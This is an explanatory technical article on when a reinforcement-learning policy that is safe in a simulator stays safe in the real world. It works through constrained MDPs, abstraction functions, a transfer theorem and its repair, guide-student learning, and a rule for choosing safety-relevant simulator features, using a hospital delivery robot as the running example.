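# Sim-to-real transfer of safety: which features a simulator must contain for a learned policy to stay safe in the real world

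## What does it mean for a policy's safety to carry over from a simulator?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a machine's behaviour in a simulator and then using that behaviour in the physical world. Most work on it comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a car, a program) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. The simulator is usually software, but it can also be a laboratory. The real setting in which the policy will later act is called the target environment. A policy can respect every safety limit in the simulator and still cause harm in the target environment because the simulator lacked something on which safety depended.

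Engineers train in simulators anyway, and *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives two reasons, safety and speed. An agent learning by trial and error in a real hospital ward would have to hit people to learn to avoid them, whereas a simulated collision hurts nobody. Simulation is also much faster. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports running up to 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. A real robot making fifty decisions a second would need about 46 days of continuous running to take as many steps.

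### The constrained problem

Suppose a robot delivers medicines in a hospital. It observes its distance to people, its speed, how wet the floor is and which room it has to reach, and many times a second it decides how to steer and whether to speed up or brake. It earns reward for deliveries, and it must not hit people. The floor is sometimes wet from mopping.

The standard model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Its state describes the robot and its surroundings fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what happens next. An observation is the part of the state that the sensors report, which in practice is not all of it. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey, points out that a robot may see how an object looks and moves without knowing its mass or friction. For now, the sensors in the hospital example report all four features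 exactly, and those features make up the state. The model also includes the dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state after each action. Finally, it has a reward and a separate cost, a number recorded at each step when something unsafe happens. The robot's cost is 1 for each collision.

Why keep the cost apart from the reward? A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision, but would then have to say how many deliveries a collision is worth. With a separate cost the designer only has to name a limit, and the agent looks for the most rewarding policy that stays within it. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, write the problem as

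$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and d is the cost limit. 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, where an episode is one run of the task, such as one delivery. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at the start counts as 1 and one a hundred steps later counts as about 0.37. The policy's cost return is the expected discounted total of its future costs.

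Discounting is a little awkward for safety because a policy can lower its cost return just by postponing collisions. Tangri and Calliess give costs their own discount factor, which a designer can set closer to 1 than the discount factor for rewards.

### What "safe" promises

In a CMDP, a policy is safe if its cost return, averaged over the situations in which an episode may start, is no higher than the limit. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "safe" because it only limits an average. Suppose the hospital sets the limit at 0.1 collisions per delivery. Ignoring discounting, a robot that bumps into one person on every tenth delivery counts as safe, and so does one that makes 99 clean deliveries and hits ten people on the hundredth. Yang and colleagues state that their constraint applies to whole episodes, so an agent may take a few unsafe actions within one.

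There are stricter definitions of safety, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven. One caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode. Another requires the total cost to stay under the limit with probability 1, which rules out the robot whose hundredth delivery is terrible. Others apply to each step separately, and the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers hard limits of this kind.

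These definitions are more closely related than they look. Wachi and colleagues connect two of their formulations using the fact that the probability of at least one collision can never exceed the expected number of collisions. The hospital's limit of 0.1 therefore also guarantees that, in the long run, at least nine deliveries in ten involve no collision. A limit of zero would require collisions to have probability zero, because costs are never negative, but As and colleagues assume a limit above zero. Wachi and colleagues also note that reward usually falls as the safety constraint tightens. If a robot must never touch anybody under any circumstances, its best policy may be to stay on its charging dock.

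Whichever definition is used, it covers only the harms that the cost records. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" to mean much more than avoiding injury and damage. It includes other problems, such as hazardous or misunderstood instructions and task states from which the robot cannot recover. A cost of 1 per collision records none of these, and a delivery robot that blocked a fire door all night without hitting anything would incur no cost.

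### Where the simulator and the world differ

Under the CMDP definition, safety carries over when a policy that stays within the cost limit in the simulator also stays within it in the target environment, even if the two cost returns differ. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, a difference between two environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given policy performs in them. The paper argues that a simulator cannot copy reality exactly, but that transfer can still succeed because a policy can be robust to the remaining differences. It measures the performance gap as an absolute difference. For safety, the direction of the difference also matters, because a simulator that understates danger leads to collisions, while one that exaggerates it only makes the robot overly cautious.

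A dynamics gap is a difference between the simulator and the real world in how states follow from actions. Friction is the usual example. A robot that brakes with its wheels needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, it stops in about 19 centimetres on a dry floor with a coefficient of 0.6, but needs four times that distance, about 76 centimetres, on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.15. A policy trained only on dry floors could learn to start braking half a metre from a person, which would avoid a collision in the simulator but not on the wet floor.

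An observation gap is a difference between what the agent can observe in the simulator and in the real world. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names two common sources. The simulator may give the policy complete and perfect information where real sensors give partial, noisy or late readings, or the same situation may reach the policy in a different form, through a sensor with a different resolution or calibration. For example, *Physical AI* notes that depth cameras tend to lose their readings on shiny surfaces. A robot that had exact distances to every object in simulation may therefore get no reading from a steel trolley that a nurse is pushing towards it. An observation gap also arises when one environment has a feature that the other lacks.

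One omission can cause both gaps. If the simulator has no variable for wetness, the policy cannot learn to respond to wetness, and the simulator cannot make friction depend on it. A single friction coefficient cannot be right for both dry and wet floors, even if engineers adjust it to match measurements of how the real robot brakes. *Physical AI* makes the general point that calibration can fix a wrong parameter, but no parameter value can repair a model that omits a mechanism.

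Engineers can't rely on watching a simulation to find its errors. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, notes that many simulators simplify the physics of contact to save computing time, and that the resulting motion can look plausible while being dynamically wrong. Training can make the problem worse because it optimizes for reward in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may perform very well there simply by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies.

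### Success can carry over without safety

A robot can do its task well without being safe, because reward and safety violations depend on different things. A delivery robot that slides into a visitor on a wet floor can still deliver the medicines, and the hospital's statistics on completed deliveries will not show the collision.

*OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark whose simulator tracks damage to objects, shows that a policy can complete a task on a real robot without doing so safely. Researchers trained policies in simulation to shelve a cereal box and to pour water, then ran them on a real robot arm for twenty trials per method. Policies whose training ignored damage completed the task in 70% of trials, but safely in only 5%. Policies whose training took damage into account completed it about as often, in 75% of trials, and safely in 65%. The trials were few, and "safe" meant only that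 no breakage, spill onto a sensitive object or unsafe contact was visible, but a difference between one safe trial and thirteen is hard to attribute to chance.

Something similar happened on a four-legged walking robot, the Unitree Go1, when As and colleagues compared their own method with domain randomisation, which means training across many simulator versions with varied parameters. The policies trained with the new method stayed within the cost limit on the real robot, while those trained with plain domain randomisation exceeded it by a wide margin, although they had met it in simulation. Both kinds of policy lost a comparable amount of reward in the transfer, so reward alone would not have shown which ones broke the limit.

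A policy can complete its task and still be unsafe, even without a change of environment. *SafeStage* (2026) reports tests of four policies for robots that handle objects on spoken or written instruction; in 23.90% of all runs, the robot completed the task but violated the safety requirement. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), another benchmark for such robots, between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned policy's successful runs violated the safety specification. These figures do not measure transfer, but they show that a success rate is a poor substitute for a safety measurement, both in a simulator and in the real world. Comparing success rates between the two therefore cannot show whether a policy stayed safe.

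A policy can also become less successful in the real world while staying about as safe. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trained a deliberately cautious policy and ran it 500 times on a real wheeled robot. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0%, while its safety rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%. Because of sensor noise and motor delays, the robot reached fewer of its goals, but it kept clear of obstacles about as often. This result is encouraging but limited, because the researchers had arranged the laboratory to match the simulated layout, so the robot never faced an unfamiliar one. It also fits a remark by Kim and colleagues that a robot can fail safely by detecting a risk early and giving up the task to avoid harm.

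### Which features can the simulator do without?

Every simulator omits something. Aljalbout and colleagues begin their recipe for sim-to-real transfer by advising that all variables relevant to the application be represented. This advice is sound, but it doesn't specify which variables are relevant. To ask that question precisely, we need a way to write down what a simulator leaves out.

The tool for this is an abstraction function, φ: a map from what the agent observes in the target environment to what the simulator represents. Suppose the hospital's simulator models only distance and speed. Then

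$$\varphi(\text{distance},\ \text{speed},\ \text{wetness},\ \text{goal room}) = (\text{distance},\ \text{speed}).$$

The map merges different real states into one simulator state. A robot two metres from a person and moving at 1.5 metres per second is in the same simulator state whether it is on a dry floor heading for the pharmacy or on a wet floor heading for the maternity ward.

Yang and colleagues also use the map φ, which they write as Ξ, to run the trained policy in the real world. The robot observes all four features, φ discards two of them, and the policy chooses an action from the remaining two. The action in real state s therefore comes from π(φ(s)). The policy treats merged states alike, so it will use the same learned braking distance on wet and dry floors.

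Whether that does any harm depends on the feature. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows its own position and the position of a threat, and later has to visit a goal that did not exist in the simulator. A policy can avoid the threat without knowing the goal, but it cannot find the goal, so they train a second policy for that. The hospital robot's goal room seems similar, since the robot can keep its distance from people without knowing where it is going. Wetness is more troublesome because it changes how far the robot slides, and so whether it collides with someone. It does this without affecting the immediate cost, which at two metres from a person is 0 whether the floor is wet or dry. This makes wetness a safety-relevant feature, meaning a part of the state that affects present or later cost, directly or through other features.

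Yang and colleagues proved that safety carries over if φ satisfies a condition on the states it merges. The central question is which features φ can drop while a policy that is safe in the simulator stays safe in the corridor.

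## When is a policy that is safe in the simulator provably safe in the real world?

Yang and colleagues prove that if φ drops only features that don't affect future costs, then every policy that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real world. The proof is short and correct, but its condition on φ, as printed, is so strong that the abstraction in the paper's experiments doesn't meet it. That condition is easy to repair. The proof also assumes that the simulator already models safety accurately, and this limitation is not easy to fix.

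### The theorem

The theorem compares cost returns after a given first action. $Q^{c}_{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. For the delivery robot, s might be "two metres from a person, moving at 1.5 metres per second on a wet floor, heading for the pharmacy", and a might be "keep this speed".

Yang and colleagues make three assumptions. The agent has the same actions in both environments, since otherwise the policy might choose something that the real robot cannot do. The simulator's cost limit is no higher than the real one. And φ is a cost-return-irrelevant abstraction, meaning that it merges real states only if their cost returns are equal:

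$$\varphi(s)=\varphi(s')\;\Rightarrow\; Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi}(s',a)\quad\text{for all } s,\,s',\,a \text{ and } \pi .$$

From these assumptions they derive a lemma. Take any policy π trained in the simulator, and write π∘φ for the same policy as the real robot runs it, choosing actions from φ(s). The two have the same cost return:

$$Q^{c,\text{sim}}_{\pi}(\varphi(s),a)=Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi\circ\varphi}(s,a).$$

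After that, the theorem takes one line:

$$Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi\circ\varphi}(s,a)=Q^{c,\text{sim}}_{\pi}(\varphi(s),a)\le d_{\text{sim}}\le d_{\text{real}} .$$

The hospital could set both limits at 0.1 collisions per delivery, or it could train against a stricter limit of 0.08. The theorem doesn't need that margin, because the lemma shows that the two cost returns are exactly equal. The margin is still useful in practice, because the real robot stays within its limit even if the two returns differ by up to 0.02.

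The first inequality in the chain is stricter than the CMDP definition of safety because the limit applies in every state and after every first action, not just on average. A policy that meets the weaker CMDP definition in the simulator also meets it in the real world, as long as simulated episodes start in each merged state as often as real ones do. Under that condition the averages agree, because the lemma holds for each state separately.

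### A simulator made by averaging the real world

None of the three assumptions concerns the simulator's dynamics. Those come in through an appendix, where Yang and colleagues define the simulator in terms of the real world. Let x be a simulator state, and let φ⁻¹(x) be the set of real states that φ merges into it. Each real state gets a weight w(s), and the weights within each merged set add up to 1. The simulator's dynamics and costs are then weighted averages of the real ones:

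$$P^{\text{sim}}(x'\mid x,a)=\sum_{s\in\varphi^{-1}(x)} w(s)\sum_{s'\in\varphi^{-1}(x')}P^{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a),\qquad c^{\text{sim}}(x,a)=\sum_{s\in\varphi^{-1}(x)} w(s)\,c^{\text{real}}(s,a).$$

If φ drops wetness and the weights are 0.9 for dry and 0.1 for wet, then at each step the simulated robot moves as it would on a dry floor with probability 0.9 and as it would on a wet floor with probability 0.1.

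The theorem places no further restriction on the weights, because when all the states in a merged set have the same cost return, any weighted average equals that cost return. An engineer could even put all the weight on one state. For example, if the goal room doesn't affect safety, it is enough to simulate only deliveries to the pharmacy.

Yang and colleagues average the probabilities of the starting states in the same way, which looks like a mistake, because these probabilities should be added. Suppose an episode starts in one of two real states with probability ½ each, and φ merges the two with weights of ½. The formula then gives the merged state a probability of ½ instead of 1. The lemma doesn't depend on the starting probabilities, so correcting them doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

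### Why the cost returns agree

The proof uses an imaginary process that runs for T steps in the simulator and then switches to the real world. Let $Q_T$ be its cost return under the policy π, which acts through φ after the switch. When T = 0, the process runs in the real world from the start, so $Q_0$ is the real cost return.

With T = 1, the process starts in a simulator state, moves to one of the real states merged into it according to the weights, and continues from there in the real world. Its cost return is a weighted average of the real cost returns from those states. The condition on φ makes these returns equal, so the average equals each of them.

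For larger T, suppose the claim holds for T − 1 steps. Adding one simulated step at the front and inserting the definitions of the simulator's costs and dynamics gives

$$Q_T(\varphi(s),a)=\sum_{u\in\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(s))}w(u)\Big[c^{\text{real}}(u,a)+\gamma\sum_{u'}P^{\text{real}}(u'\mid u,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid\varphi(u'))\,Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi\circ\varphi}(u',a')\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the cost now plus the discounted cost return from the next state on, all in the real world, which is the real cost return of state u. This value is the same for every u in the sum, and the weights add up to 1, so $Q_T$ also equals the real cost return.

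Yang and colleagues leave the last step, letting T grow, to the reader. The process with T simulated steps and the pure simulator can differ only after step T, and discounting shrinks the contribution of those later steps towards zero. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, everything after step 1,000 adds at most 0.0043 to the cost return. The simulator's cost return therefore equals the real one. This step needs a discount factor strictly below 1, which Yang and colleagues require in the published version.

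### What if the simulator is not an average of the real world?

Engineers instead build most simulators by writing down equations of motion, estimating a mass and a friction coefficient, and hoping that the result is close to the real system. For such a simulator, all three assumptions can hold and the conclusion can still be false.

Suppose a hospital floor is always dry but more slippery than the engineers believe. The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.6, and the true value is 0.3. The simulator represents every feature, so φ merges nothing and its condition holds. The actions and cost limits are also the same. In the simulator, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second stops in 19 centimetres, so the policy learns to start braking 30 centimetres from a person. The real robot needs 38 centimetres to stop. The lemma is false here because the simulator's dynamics are not an average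 of the real ones, and the three assumptions don't require them to be.

The theorem covers one form of observation gap, in which features are missing from the simulator, and assumes no dynamics gap in anything that affects costs. An earlier workshop version, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), is more explicit, assuming from the start that the simulated task is the result of applying φ to the real one. The 2023 paper lists this assumption as a limitation, noting that the simulator may not provide useful safety information if the cost function or the distribution of trajectories changes. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) also describes earlier transfer as safe only while the new environment preserves the safety-related dynamics, and tries to extend the guarantee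 to environments that do not.

The chain of inequalities needs the lemma in only one direction, so the requirement is slightly less severe than it looks. If a policy stays within the cost limit in the simulator, and its cost return there is at least as high as in the real world, the real robot also stays within the limit. A simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.2 would be wrong about the slippery hospital, but the robot would learn to brake too early rather than too late. The simulator would still have to exaggerate danger throughout, and a simulated floor that makes braking harder may make some other behaviour look safer than it is.

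An exact average does not guarantee safety, however, if φ merges states with different cost returns. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's floors are wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.15, and the rest are dry, with a coefficient of 0.6. If φ drops wetness and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 everywhere, the simulator draws wet or dry afresh at every step. At fifty steps a second, the draws largely even out while the robot brakes, so it slows down as if the coefficient were 0.555 and stops in about 21 centimetres. A policy that starts braking half a metre from a person would almost never collide in this simulator. But a real wet floor stays wet for the whole manoeuvre, which the simulator doesn't represent, so the robot needs 76 centimetres to stop and every such encounter on a wet floor ends in a collision.

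### For which policies must the condition hold?

The condition on φ covers every policy π that could run in the real world. Yang and colleagues stated in 2022 that merged states must have equal values "for all actions and all policies". The condition goes back to a 2006 classification of abstractions. Walsh, Li and Littman summarised that classification in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* and described the relevant type as one that preserves the values of actions for all policies.

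This requirement is far too strong if taken literally. The counterexample and fix below are not in the paper by Yang and colleagues, but they use only its definitions.

Imagine a robot at a junction. To its left is a hazard that costs 1 to cross, and to its right the way is clear. Its goal is either on the left, beyond the hazard, or on the right. The simulator has no goals, so φ merges these two real states. Now consider a real-world policy that heads for the goal, and let the robot's first action be to wait for one step. Waiting costs nothing. On the next step, the robot with its goal on the left enters the hazard and pays a cost of 1, discounted once, and after that it incurs no further costs. The robot with its goal on the right pays nothing at all. Hence

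$$Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi}(\text{goal left},\ \text{wait})=\gamma,\qquad Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi}(\text{goal right},\ \text{wait})=0 .$$

The cost returns differ, so φ is not cost-return-irrelevant as defined. Yet Yang and colleagues drop the goal in their experiments and use this as their example to explain the theorem.

The same problem arises for features other than goals. If a feature stays fixed for the whole episode and the robot's choices affect the robot's costs, then some policy acts carefully for one value of the feature and recklessly for another, so its cost return depends on the feature. For example, a policy could make the robot run into people only in corridors with green walls. No sensible training method would produce such a policy, but the condition, taken literally, covers every policy, so it would require the simulator to include the colour of the walls.

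The proof never needs such policies. In the long formula above, the policy appears only as $\pi(a'\mid\varphi(u'))$. It receives a simulator state, so it cannot respond to anything that φ has dropped. The two places where the proof replaces one real cost return by another also involve only the policy π∘φ. It is therefore enough to require

$$\varphi(s)=\varphi(s')\;\Rightarrow\; Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi\circ\varphi}(s,a)=Q^{c,\text{real}}_{\pi\circ\varphi}(s',a)\quad\text{for all } s,\,s',\,a \text{ and every simulator policy } \pi .$$

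Strictly, the requirement needs to hold only for the policy the robot ends up running. But nobody knows before training which policy that will be, so a guarantee given in advance has to cover every policy that acts through φ.

*Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related result for rewards, limited to policies defined on the merged states. It uses bisimulations, which merge states only if they have equal immediate rewards and equal chances of reaching each merged state. Under any such policy, states that are merged together have the same distribution of returns. The counterpart of bisimulation for costs is cost-model irrelevance. The junction is an example of why such a result could not cover all policies. There, φ merges only states with equal immediate costs and equal chances of reaching each merged state, but the goal-seeking policy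 still acts differently in them.

Of the hospital robot's two doubtful features, the goal satisfies the repaired condition, but wetness still fails it. A policy that cannot observe the goal turns the same way at the junction wherever the goal is, so its cost return is the same in both states. For wetness, suppose a policy ignores it and starts braking half a metre from a person, and the robot begins two metres away at 1.5 metres per second. The cost return is 0 on a dry floor, but on a wet floor, at fifty decisions a second, the robot hits the person after about 71 steps, still moving at almost 0.9 metres per second. With γ = 0.99, the cost return is then 0.99⁷¹, or about 0.49.

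The repaired condition fails, strictly speaking, if an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal room, as a delivery does. A robot close to its goal then has less time left in which to hit anybody, and that alone lowers its cost return. The failure is harmless if simulated episodes continue after arrival, because costs are never negative and the simulator can only overstate them.

### From a safe guide to a useful student

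Because the policy that carries over cannot find the goal, Yang and colleagues use it only as a guide for a second policy, the student. The guide learns in the simulator to move about without exceeding the cost limit. The student learns the task in the real world, where it can observe the goal but should not exceed the limit even while learning.

The guide is trained without the task reward, so the same guide can help with many tasks. With no reward, it could satisfy the cost limit by standing still or circling in a corner, which would be of little use to a student that needs to explore. It therefore receives an artificial reward for the distance it moves at each step, plus a bonus for varied actions. The training algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, subtracts a multiple β of the estimated cost return from the policy's objective. It raises β when the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it when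 the policy is within the limit.

In the real world, the guide helps the student in two ways. First, the student earns extra reward for actions that the guide would have been likely to choose. The student's own β weights this reward, so the incentive to imitate the guide is strong while the student is unsafe and fades as it becomes safe. Second, the guide can take control. In the variant that worked best, the student acts from the start of each episode until it first incurs a cost, and the guide then acts until the episode ends. Another variant starts with the guide mostly in control and hands over to the student at a fixed rate.

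The theorem covers the guide, and not this mixture of guide and student. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the student causes the first cost at step k. If the guide's cost return from the next state on is at most d, the cost return of the whole episode is at most

$$\gamma^{k}\,(1+\gamma d).$$

With d = 5, γ = 0.99 and a cost on the first step, this comes to 5.95, slightly over the limit. The bound also shows why the guide has to be safe from any state where it takes over, not just on average from the usual starting positions. Yang and colleagues train the guide to satisfy the limit across the states it encounters.

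The switch works much better for some cost limits than for others. In the hospital, where the only cost is a collision, the guide would take over only after the robot had hit somebody. An untrained student that hits one person per delivery would far exceed a limit of 0.1, however well the guide behaves afterwards. The switch would protect patients only if the cost counted something milder that comes before a collision, such as passing too close.

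### The Safety Gym experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a simulation engine in which a robot crosses a flat map to reach a goal while avoiding hazards and fragile vases. The robot does not know its own position. It detects where objects are relative to itself, using a simulated lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). Every unsafe interaction costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. There were three tasks:

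| Task | Robot | Obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | One hazard | Hazard and goal stay in place | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | Four hazards, four vases | Position of the goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | Eight hazards, one vase | Positions of the goal and all obstacles | 25 |

Yang and colleagues measure the benefit of transfer with the safety jump-start. This is how much closer to the cost limit an agent is in its first episodes when it uses knowledge from the simulator instead of learning from scratch. If the agent with simulator knowledge is already within the limit, the jump-start is the amount by which the agent learning from scratch exceeds the limit. A companion measure is how many fewer interactions an agent needs to become safe when it uses that knowledge.

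Yang and colleagues compared their method with five others, running each ten times with different random seeds. SAC-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) learned from scratch. CPO improves a policy in small steps that are meant to respect the constraint. Two more methods were the same algorithms after pre-training on the guide's artificial reward. The fifth, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), served as an upper bound because it had an expert already trained on the target task. Unlike the guide, the pre-trained agents and EGPO had the advantage of the goal sensor in their source task.

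Only EGPO and the guide-and-student method with the switch behaved safely throughout training on all three tasks. The agents learning from scratch exceeded the limit early on and never became safe on the dynamic task. Pre-training did not make the other two agents safer and sometimes made them worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that a policy trained for one reward adapts poorly to another. If that is right, even a safe policy is a poor starting point for further training. The gradual handover also failed to keep the robot safe on the two harder tasks.

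They also tested the student alone, without the guide. Only the method with the switch produced a student that was both safe and good at its task in all three environments. EGPO's student, which had relied on the expert's interventions, was not safe by itself. In further tests on the static task, when only the student collected experience, it broke the limit early in training. When only the guide did, training was safe, but the student never learned a safe policy that solved the task well.

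These are good results for the learning method, with a few qualifications. The plots show averages and standard deviations over ten runs, so individual runs may exceed the limit even when the average is below it. The plotted costs also seem to be undiscounted, since the scale for the static task runs to 300, whereas a discounted total with γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step cannot exceed 100. The comparison also leaves out all of the guide's training in the simulator. Yang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that one guide can serve many tasks, so its training per task becomes negligible as the number of tasks grows.

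For the question of transfer, the choice of φ matters more. Yang and colleagues split the robot's observations into a safety-related part $x_c$ and a part $x_r$ from the lidar that detects the goal, and define

$$\varphi([x_c,\,x_r])=[x_c].$$

The abstraction only removes the goal sensor. The "real world" in these experiments is the same simulation engine with a goal added, so robots and obstacles follow the same physics in both. The experiments therefore include no physical differences, such as a wet floor, and could not have revealed safety-relevant errors in the simulator. They test whether a student can learn safely from a guide that is almost certainly safe.

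### A teacher without a guarantee

A later method also uses a teacher but lacks the guarantee. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to change lanes on a highway. The teacher takes over for the rest of the episode once the cost exceeds a threshold. The cost at each step grows as the gap to a nearby vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds of driving, so a near miss is enough to trigger a takeover. If the teacher has intervened less often than a chosen reference rate, the threshold rises and the student gets more freedom.

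In medium traffic, the finished student crashed in 1% of episodes and had an average cost of 0.11. A constrained learner without a teacher crashed in 5% of episodes and had an average cost of 0.68. The teacher alone also crashed in 1% of episodes, but its average cost was 0.25, so the student was safer than its teacher as measured by average cost.

Huang and colleagues use the teacher as a source of useful habits, without assuming that it is safe in the new environment. They prove a bound on the difference in reward between the teacher and the mixture of teacher and student, but state that their analysis does not establish that the cost limit holds. They also tested the policies in the simulator against replayed traffic recorded on a California highway. The student's crash rate rose to 9%, still below the 15% of the learner without a teacher. Some of that increase may come from the replay,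 because recorded cars follow their original paths and cannot brake for the car the policy controls.

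## Which features must the simulator contain?

Engineers cannot check the repaired condition directly, because it compares total future costs under every policy that the simulator might produce. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives a stricter condition that compares only single steps, and a rule for finding features that satisfy it. The rule starts with the features in the cost function, adds every feature that influences them, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. By this rule, the hospital simulator must include wetness, even though the cost counts only collisions, but it can leave out the goal room.

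### A condition on single steps

An abstraction function φ is cost-model-irrelevant if it merges two states only when they have equal immediate costs and equal chances of reaching each merged state:

$$\varphi(s_1)=\varphi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\; c(s_1,a)=c(s_2,a)\ \text{ and } \sum_{s'\in\varphi^{-1}(x)}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in\varphi^{-1}(x)}P(s'\mid s_2,a)$$

for every action a and every simulator state x.

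This definition doesn't mention a policy, but it ensures that merged states have equal cost returns after the same first action, under every policy that acts through φ. For any such policy, let D be the largest difference between the cost returns of two merged states after the same first action. Both states incur the same cost now and lead to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities. The policy acts the same way throughout each group, so the cost returns from the next step onward differ by at most D. Discounting reduces this bound to γD, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be 0. The transfer theorem therefore applies, provided that the simulator is a correct average of the real world. Simão and colleagues use episodes of fixed length without discounting, where the same argument works backwards from the last step.

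Cost-model irrelevance sometimes keeps states separate when safety doesn't strictly require it. For example, with γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.99 now has the same discounted value as a cost of 1 at the next step. Two states that differ only in this way have equal cost returns, but the condition still doesn't allow them to be merged.

### Tracing a cost back to its causes

The rule needs a CMDP whose state consists of separate features. In such a factored CMDP, the next value of each feature depends on the action and on a few current features, its parents. The probability of a whole next state is then a product with one factor per feature:

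$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i P\big(s'_i \mid \text{parents of } i \text{ in } s,\ a\big).$$

An engineer starts with the features in the cost function and adds their parents, which are the features that affect them under at least one action. The engineer then adds the parents of those parents, and so on until a round adds nothing new. The simulator keeps the final set, which Simão and colleagues call the ancestors of the cost, and drops all other features.

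For the delivery robot, a collision means that the distance to a person has reached zero, so the cost depends on distance alone. The rest follows in three rounds:

| Round | Features so far | New parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance | Speed |
| 2 | Distance, speed | Wetness |
| 3 | Distance, speed, wetness | None |

Speed determines how the distance changes, and wetness determines how much speed the robot loses when it brakes. During the few minutes of a delivery, wetness depends only on its own earlier value, so the process adds no more variables there. If the simulator had to cover a whole day, it would also need the mopping schedule, which directly affects wetness. The process never reaches the goal room because the goal room has no direct effect on how the robot or anybody else moves. It can affect collisions only through a policy that observes it.

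A simulator that included only what the cost function mentions would model only distance. Adding the direct causes would bring in speed, but the robot would still slide into people on wet floors.

The single-step condition leads to the same conclusion. In two states that differ only in wetness, the robot is two metres from a person and moving at 1.5 metres per second. Neither state incurs a cost. But if the robot brakes for a fiftieth of a second, the friction coefficients used earlier give a speed of 1.38 metres per second on the dry floor and 1.47 on the wet one. These are different simulator states, so φ may not drop wetness.

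In their supplement, Simão and colleagues prove that the rule always produces a cost-model-irrelevant abstraction. Two merged states agree on every feature that φ keeps. These include every feature in the cost function, so both states have the same immediate costs. They also include the parents of every kept feature, so the kept features have the same probability of taking each next value from either state. The dropped features may change differently, but the probabilities of their next values sum to 1, so they don't affect the probability of moving to each abstract state.

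In a talk on the paper, Simão and colleagues use the example of an electric taxi that must not run out of power. Its safety depends on its battery and its location, which determines whether it can recharge. The simulator can omit the waiting passenger, although the taxi cannot earn money without one.

The rule may not allow an engineer to drop anything. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, tried a similar method, which removes whole variables, on standard benchmark problems. In 38% of them it could remove nothing, because every variable mattered in at least some states. They obtained smaller models by grouping values instead, for example by treating all battery levels above some threshold alike. The simplest version of this method kept less than a fifth of the states in 13 of the 14 remaining benchmarks. However,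 the method must solve the full model first, and even the best way of grouping states led to good policies in only 5 of the 14. Simão and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule may not find the smallest adequate set.

### What happens to the numbers without wetness

Suppose that late braking leads to a collision with probability 0.01 per delivery on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one. Most deliveries involve no close encounter, so even on wet floors most end well. The hospital has tightened its limit to 0.05 collisions per delivery, and a tenth of deliveries are on wet floors. A simulator without wetness can at best reproduce the overall rate:

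$$0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.2=0.029 .$$

The policy passes. In a hospital where 40% of deliveries are on wet floors, the same calculation gives

$$0.6\times 0.01+0.4\times 0.2=0.086,$$

and the policy fails. The verdict changes when the share of wet floors passes about 21%, although the robot behaves exactly as before. On any day when all the floors are wet, the probability of a collision is 0.2, four times the limit, whatever the share over the year.

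If a tenth of deliveries really are on wet floors, the figure of 0.029 is a correct average, and the policy is safe on average, as the CMDP definition requires. But it isn't safe in every state, which the transfer theorem requires. The average also understates the risk to patients on a ward where cleaners mop just before the morning delivery.

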